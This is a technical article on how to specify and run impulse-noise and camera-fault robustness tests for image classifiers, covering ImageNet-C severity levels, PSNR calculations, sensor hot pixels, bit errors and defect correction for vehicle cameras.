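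Corruptions at the same level can differ greatly in strength. At level 3 in ImageNet-C, JPEG compression measures 26.7 decibels, impulse noise 15.2 and frost 9.7, so the squared error for frost is roughly fifty times that for compression. A higher level is also not always stronger. By this measure, elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, is weaker at level 3 than at level 1.

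The differences between collections are even larger. The image-quality collection also has a corruption called "Impulse Noise", but it measures 50 decibels at all five levels, which means the image is practically unchanged. Four more of its 24 corruptions give the same result. A tester who ran this version without looking at the images could report perfect robustness to impulse noise when the images contained practically none.

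When Becker and colleagues ran an object detector on the degraded photographs, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally hurt its performance more than the image-quality corruptions at the same level. The simulated hardware damage included abrupt failures that the usual corruptions represent poorly. They also tested three other detectors to check whether these trends hold beyond one design.

An acceptance criterion that specifies only "severity 3" is therefore too vague. It should state the software and its version, the actual setting, such as the share of pixels replaced, and a measured strength. The strength describes how much the image changed, not how hard it is to recognise. Uniform fog alters nearly every pixel, but a nearby stop sign may remain readable, which is why Becker and colleagues warn against using their measures as a substitute for testing the classifier.

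### How ImageNet-C compares with the list

The next table matches each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the nearest real failure or condition. The causes come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, Ceccarelli and Secci, and Becker and colleagues. The last column is a judgement about a camera on a vehicle.

| Corruption | Nearest failure or condition | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, shot noise | Low light; failed noise reduction | Close |
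| Impulse noise | Bit errors; dead pixels | Doubtful |
| Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | Close |
| Motion blur | Moving camera | Close |
| Zoom blur | Fast approach to an object | Weak |
| Frosted-glass blur | Condensation on the lens | Weak |
| Frost | Ice on the lens | Close |
| Snow, fog | Weather, with a healthy camera | Close |
| Brightness | Strong daylight; shutter or iris stuck open | Close |
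| Contrast | Poor lighting; faulty tone correction in the ISP | Partial |
| JPEG compression | Compression in the ISP | Close, if the camera compresses |
| Pixelation | Enlarged low-resolution image | Weak |
| Elastic transformation | Failed correction of lens distortion | Weak |

Zoom blur is a weak match because a car moves little during an exposure. At 100 kilometres an hour and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, it moves 28 centimetres, and a sign 30 metres away grows by less than 1 per cent in the picture. Elastic transformation distorts small regions irregularly, whereas a lens bends the whole picture in a smooth, fixed pattern. Frosted-glass blur imitates a frosted window, which a vehicle camera does not have in front of it. Pixelation requires a camera that delivers far fewer pixels than it should. A developer may still learn something from these four tests, but failing one is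 a poor reason to reject a classifier for a car.

The camera failures missing from ImageNet-C matter more than those it matches weakly. They include banding, dead lines, failed demosaicing, scratches, flare, frozen frames and chromatic aberration, which was so destructive in Ceccarelli and Secci's experiment. Several are easy to add. The tester can imitate banding by laying dark stripes over the image, and a dead line by setting a whole row or column to black. For failed demosaicing, the tester can keep only the colour that each pixel's filter lets through and leave the image at its original size.

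Testers should ideally apply sensor faults before the image signal processor (ISP) runs, since that is where the faults arise. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) includes a benchmark that does this, with sensor damage among its corruptions, and notes that earlier benchmarks mostly altered finished images. The benchmark leaves out faults of the ISP itself, such as a wrong white balance, so the tester has to add those separately.

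Single photographs also can't show how a fault behaves over time. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults from transient ones and from intermittent ones, which come and go. A dead pixel stays in the same place in every frame, while random bit flips appear in different places each time. If a car combines the labels from several frames, a fixed fault may be more dangerous because it can cause the same mistake in many of them.

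Frozen frames are the extreme case. If the camera keeps sending the same picture of an empty road, each image is flawless and the classifier labels it correctly, but the car may already be approaching a stop sign. No corruption can represent this, because the correct label has changed while the image has not. Becker and colleagues list repeated frames among their faults over time, but their experiments test single images, so they cannot measure the effect. Nascimento and colleagues simulated delayed information by altering what the driving software received about its surroundings at a junction, and found that the delay significantly raised the odds of a collision. The right test for frozen frames is to repeat a frame on the data link and check whether the vehicle detects the repeat, for instance from a frame counter or time stamp.

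## Generating impulse noise and setting its strength

An acceptance criterion that specifies only "impulse noise, 5 per cent" leaves most of the test undefined. Some programs apply the percentage to whole pixels and others to the colour values inside them. At least one has separate settings for the percentages of white and black noise, so entering 5 per cent for each gives 10 per cent in total.

### The algorithm

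A colour photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 50,176 pixels but 150,528 colour values. ImageNet-C's impulse noise treats every colour value separately. With the values scaled to run from 0 to 1, it works like this:

1. Choose the amount *p*, for example 0.03.
2. For each colour value, decide at random whether to replace it, with probability *p*.
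3. If so, set it to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Scale the values back to the usual range from 0 to 255.

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, give the same rule as a formula, here with 1 for the maximum:

$$\tilde{x}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2\end{cases}$$

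The benchmark's code uses a function in scikit-image, an open-source image library, for steps 2 and 3. The library's documentation describes the amount as a proportion of "image pixels", which is misleading for colour pictures because the source code (Farmonaut hosts a copy) makes a random draw for each colour value rather than each pixel.

The five severity levels use amounts of 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.27. These figures come from YAMLE, a machine-learning package that adapts ImageNet-C's code. YAMLE's listed changes to that code do not include the amounts for impulse noise.

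At the lowest level, the algorithm replaces about 4,500 of the 150,528 values. Because each pixel has three chances of being hit, the share of pixels with at least one replaced value is higher than *p*:

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

For *p* = 0.03 this gives 8.7 per cent, and for *p* = 0.27, 61 per cent. Ceccarelli and Secci blackened 500 pixels in a KITTI image to simulate dead pixels, which was about 0.1 per cent of the image. Even the mildest ImageNet-C level alters about 80 times that share, so ImageNet-C results provide little evidence of how a classifier will handle images from a camera with a few hundred dead pixels.

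The noise also looks different from salt and pepper. At the lowest level, 97 per cent of the affected pixels have only one replaced value, so a grey road gets red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow specks. A pixel normally turns fully black or white only if the noise replaces all three of its values with the same extreme, which at this level happens to about one pixel in every three images.

### From amount to measured strength

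The squared error that the noise causes follows directly from the algorithm. Replacing a value *x* with 0 gives a squared error of *x*², and replacing it with 1 gives (1 − *x*)². Each happens with probability *p*/2, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p}{2}\left[x^2+(1-x)^2\right]=p\left(\tfrac12-x+x^2\right)$$

The mean squared error (MSE) of the image is *p* times the average of the bracket over all its colour values. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE).

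If an image's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bracketed term would average exactly 1/3. The table compares the PSNR calculated from this assumption with the PSNR that Becker and colleagues measured on photographs.

| Level | Amount *p* | Values replaced (224 × 224) | Pixels touched | Predicted PSNR | Measured PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4,516 | 8.7% | 20.00 dB | 19.99 dB |
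| 2 | 0.06 | 9,032 | 16.9% | 16.99 dB | 16.98 dB |
| 3 | 0.09 | 13,548 | 24.6% | 15.23 dB | 15.22 dB |
| 4 | 0.17 | 25,590 | 42.8% | 12.47 dB | 12.46 dB |
| 5 | 0.27 | 40,643 | 61.1% | 10.46 dB | 10.45 dB |

The close match is partly luck, since the values in photographs need not be evenly spread. But the average for the bracket, calculated from the measured figures, is 0.334 at all five levels. If the amount at any one level were different, the average at that level would be different too, so the measurements are good independent evidence that the five amounts are right.

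The bracket ranges from 1/4 for a uniformly mid-grey image to 1/2 for one made only of black and white. At level 1, the PSNR of a single image can therefore be anywhere from 18.2 to 21.2 decibels. A dark night scene is close to the lower figure, because a white speck changes a black pixel more than a grey one. A tester should measure the PSNR on day and night photographs from the product's domain rather than copy it from the table.

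### Different noise under the same name

Many programs replace whole pixels, which gives black and white dots. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper* does this by applying one noise mask to all three colours. JuliaHub's *Salt and Pepper* documents one function for whole pixels and another for separate colour values.

For the same *p*, whole-pixel and per-value noise have the same expected squared error and so practically the same PSNR. But when *p* is 5 per cent, whole-pixel noise affects 2,509 pixels of the stop-sign photograph and per-value noise about 7,150. A criterion that states only the PSNR (about 17.8 decibels in both cases) would allow either version. Test results cannot be compared unless the reader knows which version each tester used.

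Impulses can also take random values instead of extreme ones. Rogue Wave's *NOISE_IMPULSE Function* has a separate random seed for the size of its impulses. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the bracket becomes 1/3 − *x* + *x*². For typical photographs this is about half as large, so the noise is 3 decibels weaker at the same *p*. Flipping a bit in an 8-bit number causes a different kind of error, whose size depends on which bit flips.

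A library's default settings can change the test. By default, Albumentations draws the amount of noise for each image at random between 1 and 6 per cent, and applies it to only half of the images. A tester who overlooked that half the images were clean would average clean and noisy accuracy and report a drop about half the real one. Tensorpack, another machine-learning library, takes separate probabilities for white and black, each 5 per cent by default, so its noise replaces 10 per cent of the colour values.

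Counting the changed values in a few hundred images and computing the images' PSNR catches mistakes like these before the classifier is tested. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) ran a similar check on six custom sensor corruptions, measuring PSNR and structural similarity on 500 images per dataset before testing any model. It required each step in severity to degrade the images further.

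Such a check cannot make different corruptions equally hard. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, includes smoke haze and dust haze with nearly the same measured contrast. In one of its tests, a detector found 39 per cent of the people in one haze and 6 per cent in the other.

### Before or after resizing

Many classifiers shrink the camera's picture before processing it. The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* takes an image that is already 224 by 224 pixels, so it adds the noise after the shrinking. Bit errors on a camera's data link occur before the shrinking, in the full-size frame.

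Suppose the frame is 896 by 896 pixels and the software averages each block of 16 pixels into one. At *p* = 0.03, about 39 per cent of the values in the small image will include at least one impulse, but in a mid-grey area a single impulse shifts the average by only 8 steps out of 255. The squared error falls to a sixteenth and the PSNR rises by 12 decibels, which makes level 1 far milder than the benchmark's version. If the software instead keeps one pixel from each block, the noise keeps its full strength.

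The tester therefore needs the product's own resizing routine, not a similar one. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) points out that different implementations of image decoding and resizing can produce different pixel values from the same file, and introduces the ImageNet-S benchmark to measure the effect on classifiers. If the product is sealed and accepts full-size frames, the tester can only add the noise before resizing.

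The strength of the noise at a given severity level also depends on image resolution. YAMLE uses weaker noise for small images. At level 5, it replaces 27 per cent of the values in a large image, 14 per cent in one 64 pixels wide and 7 per cent in one 32 pixels wide. One reason to weaken the noise is that a single pixel covers 49 times as much of a 32-pixel image as of a 224-pixel one. But severity 5 on either small size replaces a smaller share of the values than severity 4 on a large image.

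### JPEG compression after the noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so each noisy image also contains some compression damage. JPEG represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Representing a sharp speck takes many of these patterns, and rounding them spreads small errors around the speck.

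A classifier can pass or fail a test depending on whether the noise is added in the computer's memory or read from the published JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared the two using two versions of the Inception v3 network. The figures are accuracy under impulse noise, averaged over the five noise levels.

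| Training | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Images with Gaussian noise | 66.4% | 37.7% |

Training with noise appears to give a gain of 28 percentage points in one column and 3 in the other, so a supplier could honestly report the first figure and a test house the second. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which evaluated a large collection of ImageNet models, therefore lists results for the two versions separately.

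The benchmark's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the JPEG files so that everyone tests on identical images. This makes sense for ranking models, but in an acceptance test the compression should match the product's. If the camera compresses its pictures after the noise arises, the test should compress the noisy images with the same settings. Otherwise, the tester can save them in a lossless format such as PNG, which keeps them identical without degrading them further.

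### Random seeds

A seed is a starting number that makes a random generator produce the same sequence each time. Without one, each run generates different noise. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to testing object detectors, warns that results may vary slightly for this reason.

The amount of noise hardly varies. At *p* = 0.03, the number of replaced values in a 224 by 224 image has a mean of 4,516 and a standard deviation of only 66. Their positions matter more, because a speck on the edge of a letter may do more harm than one in the sky. *SwordBench* repeats its noise experiments with five seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results vary.

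Using one seed for every image is a mistake because images of the same size then receive identical specks, which imitates a camera with fixed dead pixels rather than random bit errors. *AegisBench* computes each seed from the image's identifier, the corruption, the severity and one global number, so that anyone can regenerate the same test images on any computer. The global number should stay secret until the supplier has delivered the classifier, because a supplier who knew it and had the photographs could produce the test images in advance.

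### Fixed levels or a sweep

ImageNet-C's five levels are unevenly spaced, with steps of 3.0, 1.8, 2.8 and 2.0 decibels. None of them suits a requirement to tolerate noise up to 5 per cent, because level 1 is too weak and level 2 is too strong. Some research benchmarks vary the strength instead of fixing it. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions, which combines pairs of corruptions and gradually changes their severity.

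For one product, it is simpler to test at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent noise and plot the accuracy. The curve shows whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses just beyond the required limit, which a single measurement at 5 per cent cannot show. The acceptance criterion still has to specify in advance which noise levels count. NRTK, a toolkit for robustness tests, lets the user set any amount of noise, the share of corrupted pixels that turn white, and the random seed.

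### Searching for the smallest failing amount

A tester can also find, for each image, the smallest amount of noise at which the classifier makes a mistake. The tester adds a little noise to the clean image and increases *p* until the label is wrong. This search needs only the classifier's predicted label.

In April 2017, Hosseini and colleagues used the public website of Google's Cloud Vision to test it with impulse noise, which they raised in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. On 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25 per cent noise on average, and every image had failed by 35 per cent. On 40 pictures of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8 per cent. These figures are too high because the steps were coarse: an image recorded as failing at 15 per cent may already have failed at 11.

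Ready-made versions use much finer steps. Foolbox, a library of attacks on neural networks, uses 1,000 steps by default. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019) tests up to 10,000 amounts of whole-pixel noise and can repeat the search ten times, but by default it stops at the first misclassification.

Finer steps tend to lower the reported threshold, because Baidu's program draws a new noise pattern at every step and so has more chances to find one that the classifier misreads. Suppose a classifier misreads a stop sign in 1 of every 100 patterns at any noise level between 1 and 5 per cent. A search in steps of 0.1 percentage points tries about 40 patterns in that range and has a one-in-three chance of stopping there, while a search in steps of 5 points tries only one.

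Selecting noise patterns by their effect on one classifier also makes the test less like a corruption test. Hosseini and colleagues regard their noisy images as a form of adversarial example.

To change only the strength of the noise, the tester can draw one random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each colour value and keep it for the whole search. The value turns black if *u* is below *p*/2 and white if *u* is at least 1 − *p*/2. As *p* grows, the existing specks stay in place and new ones appear. The tester can repeat the search with, say, ten patterns per image and take the median threshold.

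A classifier may fail when 4 per cent of pixels are corrupted, recover at 5 per cent and fail again at 6 per cent. A binary search can therefore miss the lowest noise level that causes a failure. Testing every level from 1 to 30 per cent in steps of 1 percentage point requires at most 30 noisy images per photograph and noise pattern, or 300,000 for a thousand photographs with ten patterns each.

The thresholds of individual images can reveal differences between classifiers that the average hides. For example, two sign readers could both fail at 14 per cent noise on average. The first fails on every image somewhere between 12 and 16 per cent, while the second fails at 15.5 per cent on nine images out of ten and at 0.5 per cent on the tenth. With a camera that produces 1 per cent noise, the first would read every sign correctly, but the second would misread one in ten.

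The median size of the noise needed for a mistake does not show this either. It would be 15.5 per cent for the second sign reader, higher than for the first. The median is useful for comparing types of noise, however. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that noise from a distribution trained to fool the classifier had a smaller median than Gaussian or uniform noise.

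For acceptance, the low end of the distribution matters most, such as the noise amount at which 5 per cent of the images have failed. The tester should also look at those images. If most of them show small or distant signs, the classifier may need to read signs from closer. If they are night scenes, the cause may be that white specks produce a larger error in dark pictures.

The search needs an upper limit, because at *p* = 1 nothing of the photograph remains and the label no longer applies. For images classified correctly at every noise level up to the limit, the test gives only a lower bound on the threshold, such as "above 30 per cent". Calculating an average would require assuming a value for these images, but the 5th percentile does not depend on their true thresholds, provided that at least 5 per cent of the images fail below the limit.

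## What the impulse-noise test assumes about the sensor

Adding 5 per cent impulse noise to finished photographs imitates a failing camera only if the camera's errors affect each pixel independently of its neighbours and each frame independently of the one before. The errors also must not depend on light, heat or exposure time. They must push values all the way to black or white, remain in the finished image, and affect about one pixel in twenty.

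A tester can easily run the test without checking these assumptions. *KS(conf)* (2018) presents a method for detecting when a classifier receives images it was not built for, and uses salt-and-pepper noise on 1 to 100 per cent of the pixels to represent hot and dead pixels. For pixels that fail with age, most of the assumptions are wrong, and the assumed frequency is off by a factor of several hundred.

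### Ordinary noise, hot pixels and upsets

Healthy sensors are noisy too. EMVA 1288 is a standard for measuring industrial cameras, and in it EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, gives the variance of a pixel's value as

$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2(\sigma_d^2+\mu_e)+\sigma_q^2$$

Here μₑ is the average number of electrons that light releases in the pixel, σ_d is the noise of the electronics, *K* is the gain and σ_q is the rounding error. The number of electrons varies by about its square root, so 10,000 electrons in good light vary by about 100 (1 per cent), and 100 electrons in poor light vary by about 10 (10 per cent). This noise changes every pixel a little, so Gaussian or shot noise resembles it much more closely than impulse noise does.

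Impulse noise therefore has to represent something rarer. The main candidate is the hot pixel, which leaks charge and so looks brighter than it should. *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Meneses, 2021), a thesis from Glenn Chapman's group at Simon Fraser University, which has measured hot pixels for more than 15 years, attributes them mostly to cosmic radiation that permanently damages the silicon. Radiation can also deposit charge without lasting damage, which leaves a bright spot in a single frame. *Detection and Analysis of Single Event Upsets in Noisy Digital Imagers* (Thomas, 2022) studies these spots, known as single event upsets. The remaining candidate is bit errors in memory or on the data link.

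### Are the errors independent between pixels?

Defects that develop in use appear to be randomly positioned. Leung, Chapman and Choi (2010) found that defects were spread uniformly over the sensor, which points to a random cause such as radiation. Manufacturing defects tend to cluster, but according to Meneses, makers find them during calibration and map them out before shipping the camera.

Other sensor faults are not independent from pixel to pixel. EMVA notes that modern CMOS sensors, the usual type, can vary from row to row and column to column. Release 4 of the standard therefore splits the fixed variation between pixels into a row part, a column part and a pixel part. A buyer whose data sheet shows a large row or column part should test the classifier on images with stripes, because the scattered dots of the impulse-noise test will not reproduce them.

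Even where the damage is random on the sensor, it may not be random in the image, because colour estimation spreads one bad site into a small patch, as the worked example below shows.

### Are they independent between frames?

This assumption fails for permanent defects, and it matters more than any of the others for a product that combines several frames.

Suppose that noise makes a sign reader miss a stop sign in 5 per cent of frames, and that the car gets five frames before it has to brake. One correct frame is enough. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five frames fail is

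$$0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003$$

or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that the noise pattern is fixed and that the pattern alone decides whether the classifier misses the sign. The five frames then fail or succeed together, and all five fail up to 5 per cent of the time. That is 160,000 times as often, with the same accuracy on single images.

Real cases lie between the two, because the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, so a hot pixel that covers part of a letter in one frame may lie beside the sign in the next. But even slight dependence between frames makes the car much more likely to miss the sign. If only a tenth of the misses come from a cause that affects all five frames, the car misses the sign in at least 0.5 per cent of approaches, 16,000 times the rate if misses were independent.

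Some studies keep the defects in the same place in every image. The formula in *KS(conf)* uses one set of dead positions and one set of hot positions for all 100,000 test images. When Ceccarelli and Secci tested a single dead pixel in their driving simulator, they put it at the bottom right of the image, where it was unlikely to hide anything important. The car drove almost normally, but this is little evidence of how it would drive if the defect covered the middle of the road.

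Single event upsets appear at new places each time, but they are rare. Meneses reports an experiment that found 300 to 500 of them per square centimetre of sensor in 1,000 dark images, each exposed for 30 seconds. At that rate, a 32-square-millimetre sensor recording continuously would pick up one every three to five minutes. At 30 frames a second, this is one bright spot in roughly 5,600 to 9,400 frames, whereas the lowest level of ImageNet-C's impulse noise alters about 4,500 values in every small image.

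Some pixels fit neither pattern. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) lists flickering pixels among the defects of a sensor for precise astronomy. These pixels stay in one place while their brightness changes.

The tester can cover both changing and fixed noise by running each test sequence once with new noise in every frame and once with the same pattern throughout. The figure to report is the share of sequences in which the classifier misclassifies every frame, alongside per-frame accuracy.

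### Do light, heat and exposure matter?

Impulse noise ignores how the camera took the picture. The brightness of a hot pixel depends on it heavily. Meneses models the output, up to the point where the pixel saturates, as

$$I=m\,(R_{\text{light}}T+R_{\text{dark}}T+b)$$

*m* is the gain and *T* is the exposure time. The first term is the signal from the scene, the second is leaked charge that builds up during the exposure, and *b* is an offset that some hot pixels have even at very short exposures.

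In a sensor whose values run from 0 to 4,095, a hot pixel might leak 5 units per millisecond and have an offset of 30. In daylight, with an exposure of 2 milliseconds and a gain of 1, the defect adds 40 units, about 1 per cent of the range, and is invisible on a sunny road. At night, with an exposure of 30 milliseconds and a gain of 8, the same defect adds 1,440 units, or 35 per cent, and appears as a bright speck on a dark road.

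Heat makes this worse. According to EMVA, the leakage, called dark current, rises roughly exponentially with temperature, although many newer sensors no longer follow a simple doubling rule. If dark current doubled every 8 °C, it would be 32 times as high in a camera that warmed from 25 to 65 °C behind a windscreen.

A test that adds the same noise to day and night images is too severe in daylight and may miss the hot, dark conditions in which defects appear together with ordinary noise and a weak signal. The data sheet may not help much, because EMVA 1288 does not yet cover the variation in dark current between pixels that makes some of them hot, and it calls for measurements at several temperatures only for the dark current. The buyer of a vehicle camera should ask for images taken in complete darkness at the highest working temperature and the longest exposure the camera will use.

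### Are the values extreme?

Salt-and-pepper noise contains equal numbers of black and white pixels. The evidence on sensor ageing doesn't support either the use of these extreme values or their equal split. Meneses reports that in thousands of camera tests the group found no truly stuck pixels, which give one fixed value regardless of the light. The pixels that seemed stuck were hot pixels with very strong leakage or a large offset. About 70 per cent of the hot pixels had an offset, though Meneses warns that the detection method may have missed weaker hot pixels without one.

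The black half of the noise is harder to justify than the white half, because hot pixels make the image brighter and are the only permanent defects in Chapman's data that develop after manufacture. Black pixels do exist, though. In the GIGAPYX measurements, 24 of the sensor's 37 defective pixels fall into a single class of hot and cold pixels, which respond too strongly or too weakly to light.

Mixing black and white impulses in one test can also hide a weakness. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) altered pixels in MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits on a black background. Black pixels had hardly any effect, while two kinds of brighter defect cut accuracy by roughly 30 and 45 per cent. In CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, the most harmful defect cut accuracy by only about 6 per cent. A classifier that reads white signs at night might behave more like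 the MNIST classifier, so it makes sense to report results for black and white impulses separately.

Bit errors are also less extreme than impulse noise. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit value changes it by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the average squared error is about 2,730. Replacing a value in a typical photograph with an impulse gives an average of about 21,700, which is about eight times as large, or 9 decibels higher. A tester who is worried about bit errors can flip bits instead, which is no harder to program than impulse noise.

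### What reaches the finished image

Consider one defective red site. In the usual colour mosaic, red sites occur in every second column of every second row, so the eight pixels around the defect have no red measurement of their own. Simple bilinear interpolation fills in the gaps by averaging the nearest red sites. The pixels directly above, below, left and right each average two red sites, one of them the defect, and so receive half of its error. The diagonal pixels average four and receive a quarter:

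$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

If the surrounding red values are 100 and the defective site reads 240, the red value becomes 240 at the centre pixel, 170 at its four direct neighbours, and 135 at the corners. The defect alters the red value of nine pixels, and their total error is four times the error at the defective site. A defective blue site has the same effect on blue values. A defective green site affects only five pixels, because green sites are twice as common. Averaged over the mosaic, each defect alters seven pixels.

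Adding an impulse to the finished image has none of these effects, because it alters only one pixel, or one colour value of that pixel, and leaves the neighbours unchanged. Meneses criticises researchers for inserting defects into the final image. In the thesis, a more elaborate interpolation method spread one red defect over a block of 6 by 6 pixels. With bilinear interpolation followed by medium-quality JPEG compression, the defect affected four compression blocks, or 256 pixels, though most of these changed only slightly.

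Defect correction can remove impulse noise from an image. *FixPix* (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the factory maps the bad pixels and stores the map in the sensor's permanent memory so that the camera can fill in those positions. The map does not include pixels that fail later, so many image signal processors also look for defects in each frame. One common method treats a pixel as defective if its value is the highest or lowest in a 3 by 3 area, and replaces it with an average or median of the values around it.

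If a pixel has a value of 240 and its eight neighbours lie between 97 and 104, the image processor's pixel correction replaces it with a value close to 100, which removes the speck. It would do the same to most isolated impulses that passed through it. A test that adds impulses after this step therefore leaves out a protection that the product has.

But correction has limits. If two hot pixels sit side by side at 240 and 250, the comparison misses the first, because 240 is no longer the highest value in its area. Sarkar and colleagues point out that none of the usual single-frame methods can handle such clusters. A weak defect can also go undetected amid the natural variation of a textured surface. Correction can also mistake a real light for a defect, since a distant traffic light that covers a single site looks just like a hot pixel. Averaging across an edge blurs the edge. Meneses adds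 that widened defects still appear whatever correction the manufacturer uses.

Hot pixels occur close together more often than one might expect. Meneses simulated a 10-megapixel sensor with randomly placed hot pixels and counted how often two of them fell within a 5 by 5 square. This happened in about 4.5 per cent of simulated cameras with 90 hot pixels and 17 per cent of those with 180. A direct calculation, in which the second defect must land on one of the 80 sites close enough to the first, gives lower figures of about 3 and 12 per cent. In both cases, doubling the number of defects roughly quadruples the risk, because it quadruples the number of pairs. *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (2019) reports that smaller pixels raise the risk further because they fail more often.

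At 5 per cent impulse noise, by contrast, 71 per cent of the affected pixels have another affected pixel in the surrounding 5 by 5 square. Ordinary correction would fail almost everywhere on a sensor this badly damaged.

Comparing several frames helps the camera find permanent defects, because the scene changes while the defects stay put. In one of Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, with 0.01 per cent bad pixels, using nine images instead of one raised the detection rate by about 20 per cent. Such a method would not detect noise that changes in every frame.

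### Bit errors on a checked link

Hendrycks and Dietterich justify the impulse-noise test by citing bit errors, which could corrupt already processed pixels at random. Whether the corrupted pixels reach the classifier depends on the error checks along the way.

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a block of data and transmits with it. The receiver repeats the calculation on the data that arrives, and if the two numbers differ, the data changed in transit. The cyclic redundancy check, the usual form on data links, reliably catches small numbers of flipped bits. A 16-bit check misses about 1 in 65,000 badly garbled blocks, and a 32-bit check misses about 1 in 4 billion.

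At the noise levels used in corruption tests, a working check would detect bit errors at once. Suppose bit errors alter 3 per cent of the values, the mildest ImageNet-C level, and the link sends each row of 1,000 values with its own checksum. Each row then has 30 wrong values on average, and the chance that a row arrives intact is 0.97 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 17 trillion, so practically every row fails the check.

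The check detects corrupted image data but does not restore the original values. What the classifier receives next depends on whether the receiver is designed to request the data again, drop the frame, fill the damaged rows with black or repeat the last good frame. The relevant test is to corrupt the data on the link and observe what the vehicle does, because a repeated frame can be more dangerous than a speckled one.

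Errors can still go undetected if they occur before the sender calculates the checksum, or in the receiving computer's memory after the check, so the buyer should ask which part of the path each check covers. If the link carries compressed video, a single wrong bit can garble a whole block of pixels or more instead of producing scattered dots.

### How many pixels really fail

The GIGAPYX sensor had 37 defective pixels, or 0.00008 per cent of the total, when any statistical outlier was counted as defective. EMVA declines to set a general definition of a defective pixel because what counts as unusable depends on the application. It recommends histograms from which each buyer can read the number of pixels beyond a chosen limit.

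That is a new sensor, and hot pixels accumulate. In *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013) fitted their growth to a power law of pixel size and ISO, the camera's gain setting. The group later extended the measurements to phone cameras, as Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels*, describe. For CMOS sensors, Meneses gives the updated formula as

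$$D=10^{-1.12}\,S^{-3.15}\,\text{ISO}^{0.522}$$

*D* is the number of new hot pixels per square millimetre per year, and *S* is the pixel width in micrometres. Halving the width multiplies the new defects per square millimetre by about nine but the number of pixels by only four, so the share of pixels that become defective each year roughly doubles. The formula includes gain because amplification makes weak defects visible.

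A vehicle camera with 8 million pixels, each 2 micrometres wide, has a sensor area of 32 square millimetres. Meneses mentions that some car makers aim for a service life of up to 20 years.

| | ISO 800 | ISO 6400 |
|---|---|---|
| New hot pixels per year | 9 | 27 |
| Hot pixels after 20 years | 179 | 531 |
| Share of all pixels | 0.002% | 0.007% |
| Share altered after bilinear interpolation | 0.016% | 0.046% |

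Even at the higher gain and without defect correction, the share of altered pixels after 20 years is about a hundredth of the 5 per cent in the stop-sign example. Before colour estimation, it is about 1/750 of that 5 per cent. Ceccarelli and Secci's detectors tolerated a larger share of defective pixels than this camera would have after 20 years.

These figures are uncertain. Chapman's group measured consumer cameras, mostly at room temperature, and a vehicle camera runs hotter. Radiation also varies with the place of use. In *Automatic Detection of In-field Defect Growth in Image Sensors*, Leung, Chapman and colleagues (2008) found more defects in cameras exposed to strong cosmic radiation, and twice as many in CCDs, an older sensor type, as in CMOS sensors. A camera in an aircraft or beside an X-ray machine needs its own measurements. In a car, however, ageing alone would produce 5 per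 cent noise only if the formula were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The camera maker may have better data. EMVA 1288 lets the maker report typical values, measurements of one unit, guaranteed values or guaranteed performance over the whole service life, as long as the maker states which in the data sheet. The buyer can learn how many defects to expect in an old camera only from guaranteed performance over the service life.

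### The test as a deliberate overload

Impulse noise need not be realistic if the tester is using it as a stress test. Inspectors load a crane beyond its rated weight to check that it has some margin, even though they don't expect anyone to lift that much. On this view, a classifier that reads signs through 5 per cent impulse noise should easily handle a few hundred hot pixels. Becker and colleagues also call synthetic corruption benchmarks effective stress tests, but they note that similar-looking degradations can differ in how likely they are to occur in real systems.

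The defence is reasonable up to a point. An overload test takes little effort to run, anyone can repeat it, and it reveals differences that a test with 0.007 per cent noise would be too mild to show. If a software update cuts accuracy under noise from 91 to 80 per cent, the drop deserves an explanation, however real cameras behave. Overload can also expose bad behaviour outside the normal range. *KS(conf)* found that the large network NASNetALarge was more confident about images of pure black and white noise than about undisturbed photographs, and always labelled the noise images "window screen". A system that relies on low confidence to detect a broken camera could therefore miss the fault.

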